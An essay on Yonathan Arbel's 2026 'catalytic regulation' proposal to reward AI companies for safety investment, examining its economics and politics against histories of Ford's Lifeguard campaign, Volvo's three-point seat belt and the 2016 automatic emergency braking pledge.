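# Catalytic regulation: rewarding AI safety before the law requires it

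## What catalytic regulation means and why it was proposed

Catalytic regulation is a proposal for governments to reward artificial intelligence (AI) companies for investing in safety when it is not politically feasible to require that investment by law. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, introduced it in an April 2026 essay, *Catalytic Regulation*, which focuses on the United States. He defines the approach as "a family of positive incentives designed to channel market forces toward safety".

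Arbel proposes four kinds of reward. AI developers would get tax credits for money they spend on safety research. Buyers would get a modest tax reduction for subscribing to AI services that a recognised body has certified as meeting a stated safety standard. Under what Arbel calls market guarantees, the government would give safety leaders priority when it buys AI systems, faster security clearances, and access to government data. The fourth reward would be prestige, through honours such as a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard showing which organisations solve known safety problems first.

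The name borrows from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction. Biochemists have long used the same words for something unrelated. For example, *Structure-Based Network Analysis of Activation Mechanisms in the ErbB Family* describes how cells regulate the catalytic activity of certain enzymes. Writers on climate policy came closer to Arbel's meaning. In *Catalytic Cooperation*, Hale (2018) described institutions that help a few first movers act, which changes everyone else's incentives to cooperate. *The EU as catalytic state?* applied the word "catalytic" to European energy and climate governance. Arbel appears to be the first to use the phrase "catalytic regulation" for government rewards for safety.

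### Rewards, duties and promises

A mandate is a legal duty that carries a penalty, or in Arbel's paraphrase, "do this or else". A company that ignores a catalytic reward breaks no law and only misses out on the money or the medal. That makes it easier to persuade a hostile legislature to accept the idea, but the company that cares least about safety is probably the most likely to turn the reward down. Arbel concedes that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard.

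In self-regulation, an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends a similar approach, in which companies develop voluntary standards through standards bodies, often with academics and civil society groups. It calls this approach "second-best" for when ideal regulation is unavailable, and accepts that the standards are not binding and that industry can capture the process. A voluntary commitment is looser still, because it is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that the company can usually drop without legal penalty. Catalytic regulation differs from both self-regulation and voluntary commitments because the government decides what earns a reward and pays for it.

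The reward can be legal protection instead of money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting AI developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. This would cost taxpayers little, but people harmed by a customer's use of a model might no longer be able to sue its developer.

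### Why companies may spend too little on safety

One reason for a government to pay AI companies for safety work that is supposedly in their own interest is that much of the benefit goes to other people. Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so that the price does not reflect it. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), a companion article to Arbel's essay, estimates that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making their systems powerful as in making them safe. It attributes this gap to an externality, since the companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while society at large carries the gravest risks, such as malicious use and loss of human control.

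Lawsuits could in principle make the companies bear those costs. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives three reasons why frontier companies, which build the most capable models, still underinvest in safety. First, they may be "judgment-proof", meaning that they cannot pay damages larger than everything they own. A catastrophe that would bankrupt a company many times over therefore deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. Second, the companies are racing each other. Third, regulation moves more slowly than the technology.

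The market rewards some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other firms that build products on it. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider therefore invests in safety. But no firm in that chain has a reason to pay to prevent harm to anyone outside it.

A separate problem is that a company that pays for a safety advance often cannot stop rivals from copying it, so it keeps too little of the benefit and invests too little. Economists call this the appropriability problem. Suppose that five AI companies compete, and that one of them could develop a method for catching dangerous errors before release. The work would cost $10 million, and each company that used the method would save $4 million that it would otherwise pay for failures.

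If all five companies use the method, they save a total of $20 million. Developing it costs $10 million, so the industry gains $10 million overall. But the company that develops it spends $10 million to save $4 million, a loss of $6 million, while each of its rivals saves $4 million without spending anything. Every company would prefer that another develop the method, so it may never be developed.

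A tax credit covering 60% of the cost would close the inventor's $6 million gap, and so would a licence fee. If each of the four rivals paid $1.5 million to use the method, the inventor would break even and every rival would still be $2.5 million better off. Arbel's market guarantees include a scheme of this kind, in which a lab could patent a safety method but would have to license it to competitors at a modest, non-discriminatory rate. This is a slightly odd item in a set of rewards, because it places a legal duty on the lab.

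The method might instead cost $25 million and also prevent $30 million of harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders of any of the five companies. The companies would still save only $20 million between them, so they would not pay for the method even if they split the bill perfectly. Yet the total benefit would be $50 million, twice the cost. Licensing could not help, because the people who gain most are not buying anything. Somebody would have to use public money, impose a duty, or make the companies liable for the harm.

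Each of those has disadvantages. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise investment in safety without public funds, but they cut the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but use public money. A tax on AI would raise revenue, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists drawbacks, including the difficulty of tying AI to specific harms and the chance that firms treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before. The economics doesn't show that rewards are the best instrument, and Arbel prefers them, at least for now, mostly for political reasons.

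### The political premise

The policy background to catalytic regulation is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which presents AI as a contest for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its first item is the removal of "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," the White House wrote (quoted in Construction Dive). Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, called part of the plan another attempt to stop the states from regulating AI.

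Arbel takes the plan as evidence that Washington sees AI policy almost entirely as an arms race with China. On that view, a legal duty on American companies puts them at a disadvantage to their Chinese rivals, which is why Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe the traditional regulatory tools as "largely unavailable". A tax credit does not slow American companies down, and no senator has to argue for restricting them. Arbel concludes that rewards can pass where mandates cannot, and that the case for rewards grows stronger as the race intensifies.

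The premise was a little too simple. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025) pointed out in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* that the plan's goals were nonbinding. Earlier that month, the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. Congress was unwilling to regulate AI, but it was also unwilling to stop the states from doing so. Rewards also face obstacles, because the proposal avoids mandates but parts of it would still need legislation. A federal tax credit requires an Act of Congress and reduces revenue, and a company has to prove that it qualifies, which involves paperwork and auditors. An administration could probably create a medal or change some of its purchasing on its own.

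As of 1 December 2026, Congress had apparently enacted no binding law specifically on frontier AI. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California, New York and Illinois do have frontier safety laws, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists them among those the federal bill would displace. In the European Union, providers of the most capable models are legally required to report serious incidents (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

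American politics has also changed since Arbel wrote. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, though groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would require companies training the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. One Democratic congressman told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their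 vote. A federal mandate still may not pass, but it looks less remote than it did in April.

The threat of regulation makes it harder to judge whether rewards work, because companies also respond to the expectation that government will impose rules if their industry does not improve. *Radical Optionality* says that AI developers want to avoid catastrophic failures partly because these "invite regulatory backlash". Suppose Congress created a safety credit in 2027 and companies then spent more on safety. They might be responding to the credit or trying to keep a stricter bill from passing, and their financial accounts would look much the same either way.

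### What the rewards are supposed to build

Arbel sees rewards as more than a stopgap, because even a Congress eager to regulate would have trouble knowing what to require. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is one reasonable candidate. But researchers have found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," Arbel writes. Rewards would pay for the research and testing methods that a later law would need.

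A government also has to know what to reward. An official who cannot tell safety work from ordinary product improvement will have as much difficulty awarding a credit as enforcing a rule. Arbel's answer is to start with common-sense certification requirements and revise them once or twice a year. This has some merit, because a badly chosen credit wastes money but does less harm than a badly chosen mandate, which can force a whole industry into the wrong practice. Still, companies would be spending money to meet a standard they expected to change within the year.

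He also expects rewards to shape the law of negligence, under which an injured person can sue somebody who failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge what counts as reasonable partly by what is common in an industry. If most leading labs ran a certain test before releasing a model, a lab that skipped it would have a harder time defending itself after an accident, and a regulator drafting a rule could point out that companies already run the test. But common practice can also protect careless companies, because a defendant can tell the court that the whole industry does little. For the argument to hold, rewards must therefore reach enough companies to make the better practice common, and one or two prominent leaders may not be enough.

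Another part of Arbel's case concerns organisational culture, the attitudes that govern what people do "when no one is looking". Employees of an AI lab know a great deal about their systems that regulators in Washington never will, so he thinks much depends on what they do unsupervised. He takes as his model what sociologists call high reliability organisations, such as nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people manage dangerous work with great care. He says every American lab has an internal "safety faction" that rewards could strengthen. The argument about culture is the most ambitious part of his case and the least supported. Nuclear plants and air traffic control operate under extensive rules, so it is hard to say how much of their reliability comes from culture alone, and Arbel admits that there is no master recipe for producing such a culture.

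Finally, Arbel claims that the measures have "little downside" because they are cheap and "foreclose nothing". He is not using them to keep mandates out, since his author page at AI Frontiers, which published the essay, also lists a piece in which he argues for government powers to tax and pause AI. But rewards could foreclose options, depending on how companies and legislators react to them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found in a theoretical model that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm. Visible voluntary progress can also give legislators a reason to put off a law.

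The essay opens with Volvo, which fitted the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. Arbel writes that American AI "needs its Volvo moment". In his telling, though, Volvo acted because its managers saw that customers cared about safety, and no government rewarded the company for it. Nor did a government reward prompt his other example of a safety culture that came before the rules, a body that the nuclear industry set up for itself after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. His examples of government rewards mostly concern other goals, such as developing medicines for rare diseases, efficient appliances and vaccines. The Volvo case shows that a company can decide by itself to make its product safer, but it isn't evidence that government rewards can lead companies to make such decisions.

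## The seat belt: Ford in 1956 and Volvo in 1959

Three years before Volvo introduced its three-point belt, Ford tried to sell American drivers a safer car. It dropped the campaign, called Lifeguard, within a year, and the car industry took this as proof that "safety doesn't sell". Arbel gives much the same account, in which Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no edge over its rivals. Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled that Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Ronan (1979) examined the sales figures in *Seat Belts*, his history for the US Department of Transportation, and came close to the opposite conclusion.

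### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

The case for seat belts grew out of research on plane crashes. Hugh DeHaven of Cornell University had studied why some people survive them, and in 1953 his group began collecting detailed reports on car crashes from police and doctors in three states. The group found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many drivers believed they were safer if thrown clear of the car. It suggested seat belts and stronger door latches. Ford then matched 81 cars that had belts with 81 similar cars that did not, allowing for the speed and type of crash, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

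Ford and Chrysler together paid half of the Cornell project's budget from 1955 to 1957, but General Motors, which sold about half of all American cars, refused to contribute. General Motors' safety engineer chaired a trade association committee which concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that it would be unethical to recommend them. Some of the committee's evidence came from an Ohio State University experiment in which researchers used window-washers' belts to strap drugged dogs into a falling cage. Ford and Chrysler would not accept the committee's report, and the association never released it.

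Ford announced its Lifeguard cars in September 1955. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror that was less likely to scatter glass. Belts and padding for the dashboard cost extra. Ford charged $25 for the two together and $16 for the padding alone, and the $9 price for the belt is presumably the difference. Ronan also puts a pair of front belts at about $30 including installation. The company raised its advertising budget by 30%, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it for safety.

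McNamara did this partly because he had read the Cornell reports and thought the industry had a responsibility to act on them. He also needed a new selling point, since Ford had barely changed the look of its cars that year while Chevrolet had restyled its own. And he told sceptical colleagues that if the industry did not deal with safety voluntarily, the government soon would. By the end of 1955 legislators had introduced seat belt bills in the Senate and several states. The threat of regulation helped McNamara win approval for Ford's voluntary campaign.

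Buyers responded better than Ford had expected. The company said that one in seven ordered belts in the first year. Ronan repeats that figure in his summary but also gives a lower one, 11.2% of 1956 Fords, or about one in nine. Limited supply may explain part of the shortfall. McNamara told a congressional committee that the makers of belt buckles, which had been supplying about 50 a month for aircraft, suddenly received orders from Ford for 1,000 a day, and that dealers ran short. Many more buyers, 45%, ordered the dashboard padding. By comparison, 25% had ordered an automatic transmission in its first year and 4% power steering, though both cost far more than a seat belt.

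The sales figures don't support the story that safety drove customers away. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8% and Chrysler slipped from 16.8% to 15.5%. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars. That is harder to believe, because Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after it had returned to advertising style and performance. The campaign probably didn't hurt Ford and may have helped in a year when the company had little else new to offer.

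Ford's management ordered the change of theme in January 1956, after Chevrolet had pulled ahead, and by late summer its advertisements did not mention safety. Ronan reports that Ralph Nader and other critics of the industry blamed General Motors. They believed that its executives had telephoned former colleagues at Ford to complain that talk of crashes hurt everybody's sales. If so, the obstacle was opposition from the largest company in the market rather than weak demand for safety.

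Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety by almost a decade and led to 200,000 deaths. The delay is plausible, since no smaller company could have paid for such a campaign, but the death toll is much too high. Ronan took Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 20,000 and multiplied the difference by ten years, which assumes that everyone would have had a belt and worn it. When Nash Motors put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, it found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

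Many of the belts on sale were also bad. When carmakers began to offer belts, the number of companies making them jumped from about eight to 125, and buyers could not judge a belt's strength by looking at it. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, bought 39 brands and found that 26 failed to meet minimum standards. The failures included belts that dealers sold as options on new Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Insurers had asked the American Standards Association to set a standard, but the carmakers' trade association, under General Motors' direction, called this premature and the project lapsed. Ford had shown that people would pay for safety, but buyers also needed someone to tell them whether the belts were safe.

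### How Bohlin's belt worked

In Sweden the government provided some of that assurance before Volvo's belt existed. In 1956 employees of the State Power Board, a public electricity company, were being hurt in its vehicles. According to Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, the board asked a small team to address the problem, and the team developed a simple belt that ran diagonally across the chest. In April 1958 the National Road Board issued rules for testing belts with a dummy on a moving cart. Manufacturers could still sell any belt, but they could also apply for official approval. Nils Bohlin, who designed Volvo's belt, thought this voluntary certification was an important reason why Swedes adopted belts and the poor designs disappeared.

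Volvo began with the diagonal belt too. Its accident investigators soon noticed that people could slide forward underneath it, which engineers call submarining, or fly out of the car if a door opened. The lap belt common in America had the opposite weakness. In a head-on crash it holds the hips, but the upper body keeps moving and folds over the belt, and the head can strike the dashboard or steering wheel.

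Bohlin had designed ejector seats for fighter aircraft at Saab before he joined Volvo in 1958. His belt combined a strap across the chest with a strap across the hips, and both met at a buckle low beside the seat, forming a V that pointed at the floor. The chest strap stops the upper body from swinging forward, and the lap strap stops the hips from sliding out underneath. The straps press on the ribcage and the pelvis, which can take far more force than the soft organs between them.

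Bohlin anchored the buckle directly to the structure of the car, below the hip, so the lap strap stayed on the pelvis and could not ride up into the abdomen. The fixed buckle also let a driver fasten the belt with one hand and tighten both straps with one adjustment. Bohlin made ease of use his first design goal because people would not wear a belt they found awkward.

The idea of three anchor points predated Bohlin's belt. An earlier design by Griswold joined the straps in a Y, with the buckle on a short length of webbing, and the Swedish company that became Klippan had applied for a patent on its own version in 1957. Y-belts were simpler to install, but the buckle sat higher, over the abdomen, and Bohlin blamed them for the serious abdominal injuries that researchers later found among people wearing three-point belts. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says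 the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was different enough to deserve a patent. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* calls the belt a demonstration of "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* adds that Bohlin started from a prototype that somebody had presented to the company.

Not everyone agreed at the time that the new belt was much better than the simpler ones. In his own crash tests, described in *Studies of Three-Point Restraint Harness Systems*, Bohlin found two three-point designs about equally effective, with a slight advantage for the one with a single sliding strap. As late as 1976, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV reported that any difference between lap belts and three-point belts was too small to justify preferring either. Bohlin (1977) reasonably objected in *Fifteen Years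 with the Three-Point Safety Belt* that the Dutch researchers had probably counted many poor Y-belts among the three-point ones, though he was also defending his own invention.

Arbel credits Volvo's sense of what customers wanted, but the people closest to the decision gave more credit to Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's president. Bohlin wrote that Engellau promoted the work out of personal interest and a belief in belts. According to Volvo Cars, a relative of Engellau's had died in a crash partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt. The company also admits that customers resisted the new belt at first. Engellau seems to have fitted it because he thought people should have it, and the commercial reward came later.

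### What Volvo did with the patent

Volvo filed for a patent on the three-point belt in Sweden on 29 August 1958, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Bohlin filed in the United States on 17 August 1959, and the US Patent Office granted him patent 3,043,625, with Volvo as the owner, on 10 July 1962. *U.S. Patent issued for three-point seatbelt* (2016) quotes the patent's description of a belt that holds "the upper as well as the lower part of the body".

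The sources are much less clear about when and how Volvo let its competitors use the design. Volvo Cars says it made the patent available to all carmakers "immediately". Arbel also dates this to 1959, when Volvo had applied for patents but would not receive the American one for another three years. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*, describes the 1962 grant as an "open patent". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from a programme that honours inventors, places the decision around 1963, when all Volvos had front belts.

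These accounts could all be partly right. Volvo might have told competitors in 1959 that it would not charge them and repeated the offer when the American patent was granted. But neither Volvo's histories nor the Lemelson-MIT profile cites a licence, an announcement from the time or a rival that took up the offer. Bohlin's 1981 history of the belt covers its development in detail without mentioning a free licence, which is a little surprising if the gift was as important as people now believe. He does mention that Klippan switched to Volvo's type of belt in 1964, which is equally consistent with a free licence or a cheap one.

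The best-known line about the gift, that the belt "had more value as a free life saving tool than something to profit from", doesn't establish Volvo's reasons either. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, found that the meme that popularized it gave no source. Jalopnik's *Volvo Gave Away Their Most Important Invention To Save Lives*, from 2013, quotes the words from another article, which was describing Volvo's reasoning rather than quoting anyone at the company.

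It is still reasonable to believe that Volvo did not charge for the patent. No one seems to have identified a competitor that paid it a royalty, and if Volvo had charged, it would have had trouble claiming for decades that it had not. But the evidence for the date and the terms comes mostly from Volvo itself.

Volvo is also the source of the claim that the belt has saved more than a million lives. In a footnote to its press release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo Cars called a similar figure an "Estimate by Volvo", based on general and in-house statistics on accidents and belt use. The number may well be right for three-point belts as a whole. But Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* attributes the million lives saved to the company's decision to waive its patent rights. That would be true only if everyone the belt saved would have gone without one had Volvo charged a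 fee. Other carmakers could have paid, used another three-point belt or waited for the patent to expire.

Many other carmakers used a different belt, even though Volvo's was supposedly free. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* claims that the three-point belt was "very soon" in virtually every car worldwide, but Bohlin wrote that until the mid-1960s, three-point belts in Sweden were almost entirely confined to Volvos. As the diagonal belt went out of favour, makers in Sweden and elsewhere turned to the Y-belt because it was easier to install and market. Volvo's better design had been available for years, but the Y-belt was displaced only when new Swedish rules effectively ended its approval in July 1966. Bohlin thought the rules reflected much of Volvo's own thinking from 1959.

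### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo also shared its accident data, which may have mattered as much as the patent. From 1958 its investigators studied crashes involving Volvo cars. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967), the largest early study, covered 37,511 people in front seats. Almost all the cars had belts, but on average people used only 26% of them. People not wearing belts died in crashes at every speed, while no one wearing a belt died in a crash below 60 miles an hour.

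Later writers have misreported these numbers. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* says that all 37,511 people wore belts and none of them died. Lemelson-MIT says the report claimed that the belt had already saved thousands of lives and cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%, but neither claim appears in Bohlin's abstract. The abstract also exists in two versions. The one from SAE, the engineering society that published the paper, gives the reduction in injuries as 0 to 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury. The copy of *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* in SWOV's library gives 40% to 90%, as does a newspaper report, The Press' *Value of Belts* (1968). The 0 in SAE's version could be a misprint for 40.

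The Press also reported that, of 2,445 people killed or injured, 360 were wearing belts and 2,085 were not. Three of the 51 people who died were wearing belts, apparently too loosely. As a rough check, if 26% of the 37,511 people in front seats wore belts, about 9,750 were belted and 27,750 were not. About 3.7% of those with belts were injured or killed, compared with 7.5% of those without, so the belt roughly halved the risk. For deaths alone, the reduction was about 80%, although three deaths are too few for a precise figure. The newspaper's totals may also include some people in back seats, which would make the belt look slightly more effective than it was.

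The comparison has other weaknesses. Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues explain in *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (1973) that the cases came from damaged cars that owners brought to Volvo dealers for repair under guarantee. People who chose to wear belts were also older on average and may have driven more carefully. Bohlin dealt with part of this selection effect by comparing people in crashes at similar speeds. He also found a benefit in about 5,000 more accidents from 1974 to 1976, a sample that leaned towards severe crashes, but its size depended heavily on which injuries he counted. Belts reduced all injuries by 24% and the most serious ones by 68%.

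The 1967 study reached governments quickly. By Bohlin's account, it played a decisive role in the United States, where officials were deciding whether to keep requiring shoulder straps in new cars, and in Australia, where governments were considering whether to make people wear belts. He added "as far as I understand", and he was not a neutral judge. Still, both governments were about to impose a duty on millions of people, and the study was by far the largest body of evidence Volvo had published. It helped them judge whether the belt worked, which a patent licence could not have done.

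### Fitting belts and wearing them

Seat belts became common in Swedish cars before the law required them. According to DPMA, more than three-quarters of new Swedish cars had belts in 1961, and in 1962 the National Road Board estimated that over 60% of all cars on the road had some kind of belt in front. The press, television and motoring organisations had promoted belts, sometimes with live crash demonstrations, and the state was approving the better designs. Bohlin thought that Volvo's decision to fit belts as standard had also pushed its competitors. Sweden required three-point belts in front seats from the 1969 model year, ten years after Volvo had introduced them.

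The United States relied more on law. In 1961, Wisconsin required front belts in new cars sold there from 1962, as Digital Trends' *Mercedes-Benz to introduce inflatable seat belts* recounts. Congress passed a national car safety law in 1966. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), their history of the agency this law created, that people then assumed that safety did not sell and that the government had to force the industry to innovate. The federal equipment rule followed in 1968, requiring belts in all forward-facing seats and shoulder straps for the two outer front seats. Since 1963, Volvo had been fitting its three-point belt to the front seats of the cars it sold in America.

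Most Americans then ignored the belts. In 1978, ten years after the federal rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) observed 84,000 motorists and found that only 18.5% of those with belts were wearing them. The figure was 44.6% among Volvo drivers. Bohlin took this as proof that people will wear belts that are comfortable. He may have been partly right, but people who cared about safety were also more likely to buy a Volvo.

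Design did make some difference to belt use. Volvo introduced a reel in the late 1960s that took up the slack and locked in an emergency, and Bohlin's accident data suggested that it increased belt use by about 25%. A "fasten seat belt" reminder increased it by more than 60%. In Swedish Volvos, the share of people in the front seats who wore belts rose from between 25% and 30% in the mid-1960s to about 40% in the early 1970s, and then to about 70% in the newest models just before Sweden made wearing them compulsory. This increase was voluntary, but it took fifteen years, even in a country with unusually strong support for belts and in the cars of the company most committed to them.

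Australian states began requiring people to wear seat belts in 1970, Sweden on 1 January 1975, and American states in 1984. The best figures on the effect of such laws come from Sweden and Germany.

| Place and time | Legal position | People wearing belts |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish Volvos, front seats, 1965–66 | No duty to fit or wear | 25–30% |
| Swedish Volvos, front seats, 1971–72 | Duty to fit | About 40% |
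| United States, 1978 | Duty to fit | 18.5% |
| Sweden, newer Volvos, just before 1975 | Duty to fit | About 70% |
| Swedish Volvos, front seats, 1975 | Duty to fit and wear | About 95% |
| Germany, before August 1984 | Duty to fit and wear, but no fine | About 60% |
| Germany, after August 1984 | Duty to fit and wear, with a fine | Over 90% |

The rise from 70% to 95% in Sweden slightly understates the law's effect, because the 70% applies only to newer cars. Across all the Volvos in Bohlin's accident sample, belt use rose from about 50% before the law to more than 90% after it.

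The German case is even more useful for judging the effect of a penalty, because belts and the duty to wear them were already in place. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but it did not punish those who refused. About 60% complied. In August 1984 it introduced a fine of 40 marks, and use rose above 90%.

Belt use in the United States began to rise sharply around 1986, as the state laws took effect. Mashaw and Harfst also credit these laws, writing that American motorists were "at last buckling up" in response. They are much less sure about car safety rules in general. NHTSA's own research suggests that much of the fall in death rates since 1966 would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology.

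Seat-belt laws save fewer lives where many people already wear belts. An official Swedish analysis found that the 1975 law reduced deaths among car occupants by about 12%, which disappointed some Swedes because Australia and France had reported better results. Bohlin attributed the smaller reduction to Sweden's low death rate and high voluntary belt use before the law. If he was right, judging belts in Sweden only by what happened after 1975 misses much of what voluntary use had already achieved.

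Market demand was enough to put belts in some cars. About one in nine Ford buyers in America chose them, and in Sweden, where good designs had public approval and one carmaker fitted belts without asking, most cars came to have them. Volvo's sharing probably helped the better design become standard, though a Swedish rule was responsible for a good part of that, and Volvo's published evidence made it easier for governments to act. But only law put belts in every new car and got almost everyone to wear them. Unlike most safety technology, a belt does nothing unless the customer puts it on for each trip, so no carmaker could take the most important step, getting people to wear belts, by itself.

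### A free patent or a modest royalty

Arbel proposes licensing AI safety patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. He hopes that a modest royalty would give the inventor "a period of competitive advantage" without slowing the spread of the method. His favourite example of a company sharing a safety invention does not fit this scheme, because Volvo, by its own account, charged nothing and nobody obliged it to share.

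Arbel proposes the royalty to solve the appropriability problem, but Volvo did not need one. Bohlin designed the belt in less than a year, and it gave the company a head start and eventually a reputation that competitors could not copy. It would be unwise to count on an AI company to act as Volvo did if it has to spend tens of millions of dollars on a safety method, particularly if its customers cannot see the result. Arbel's proposal is better than his example in this respect because it includes a royalty for such companies.

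A royalty could have repaid Volvo many times over for one engineer's work on the seat belt, while adding little to what carmakers spent on belts. Ronan reports that a belt cost a carmaker about $5 in 1956, and that fitting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million a year. If Volvo's belt had existed then at the same cost, and Volvo had charged a 5% royalty, Ford would have paid Volvo 25 cents a belt, or almost $1.9 million a year for the same number of belts.

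Yet even a 25-cent royalty might have done some harm by giving carmakers another reason to choose the Y-belt, which was easier to install. Many chose it even when the better belt was apparently free. The same could happen in AI if a company can avoid paying for a good safety method by using a similar one that works less well. To prevent this, the licence would have to be very cheap, or someone would have to set a standard that the inferior method could not meet, as Sweden did in 1966.

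Patenting an AI safety method also poses problems that Volvo largely escaped. Volvo's American application took almost three years, which is a long time to wait in AI. The Swedish patent office doubted that the belt was new, and many AI safety methods are also refinements of earlier work. Anyone could see whether a rival's car had Volvo's belt, but an AI company may be unable to find out how a competitor trained or tested its model. A competitor using the method without paying has little reason to tell anyone, so the inventor might collect nothing unless it, or an auditor acting for it, could inspect its rivals' work.

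## The 2016 pledge to fit automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect that a car is about to hit something, then warns the driver. If the driver doesn't react or brakes too gently, the system applies the brakes or adds force to them. A carmaker can therefore protect its customers just by fitting the equipment, whereas a seat belt works only if somebody fastens it. This makes automatic braking a fairer test than the seat belt of what an industry can do without a law.

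In March 2016 twenty carmakers, which sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. They made the promise to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund. The two bodies had challenged the industry to do this in September 2015 (IIHS 2016). Ten companies agreed at once, and the rest joined after several months of meetings about the details.

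### What the companies promised

The fact sheet that NHTSA (2016) published with the pledge set a deadline of 1 September 2022 for "virtually all" cars and light trucks with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds. In practice "virtually all" meant 95%. The companies counted vehicles built in the year starting on the deadline, so they had until the end of August 2023 to reach that share. They had two more years for cars with manual gearboxes. The deadline for trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds was September 2025.

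The pledge required only modest performance. IIHS tested cars on a track at 12 and 25 mph, and a system passed if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in either test or by at least 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore pass and still hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, that braking would remove 64% of the car's energy before the impact, so even this weak system was worth having. But under the pledge's wording, a system could also pass by slowing a car from 12 mph to 2 mph and doing nothing at 25 mph. The system also had to warn the driver in time, by meeting two of NHTSA's three requirements for alerts, but it did not have to detect pedestrians.

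Each company attested that its own systems met these requirements. The pledge set no interim targets, and a company that missed the deadline would pay no fine.

### Progress reports and crash-test ratings

NHTSA and IIHS relied on publicity instead. Every year each company reported what share of its vehicles had the system, and the two bodies published each company's figure. Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, helped monitor their progress. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), Consumer Reports' head of advocacy, David Friedman, said that the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", must explain how they would catch up. Fiat Chrysler had fitted the system to 14% of its vehicles that year. The following year, in Consumer Reports' *Joint IIHS-CR release*, he criticised the company again under its new name, Stellantis,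 along with General Motors.

Crash-test ratings gave carmakers a more direct commercial reason to act. NHTSA awards new cars up to five stars, and added automatic braking to the programme from the 2018 model year. IIHS gives Top Safety Pick awards, and Consumer Reports adds points to a car's score for good braking systems. Buyers can't easily test these systems themselves, just as Ford's customers couldn't tell a strong seat belt from a weak one. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, carmakers "covet" five stars because many buyers take them into account.

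Another advantage of a rating is that the testers can make it harder to earn. By 2022 most standard systems were getting the top mark in IIHS's original test, so it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) announced that the institute would drop the original test from its award criteria and add a night-time test with pedestrians, because most systems that detected pedestrians worked badly in the dark. IIHS could make these changes alone, whereas tightening the pledge would have required twenty companies to agree.

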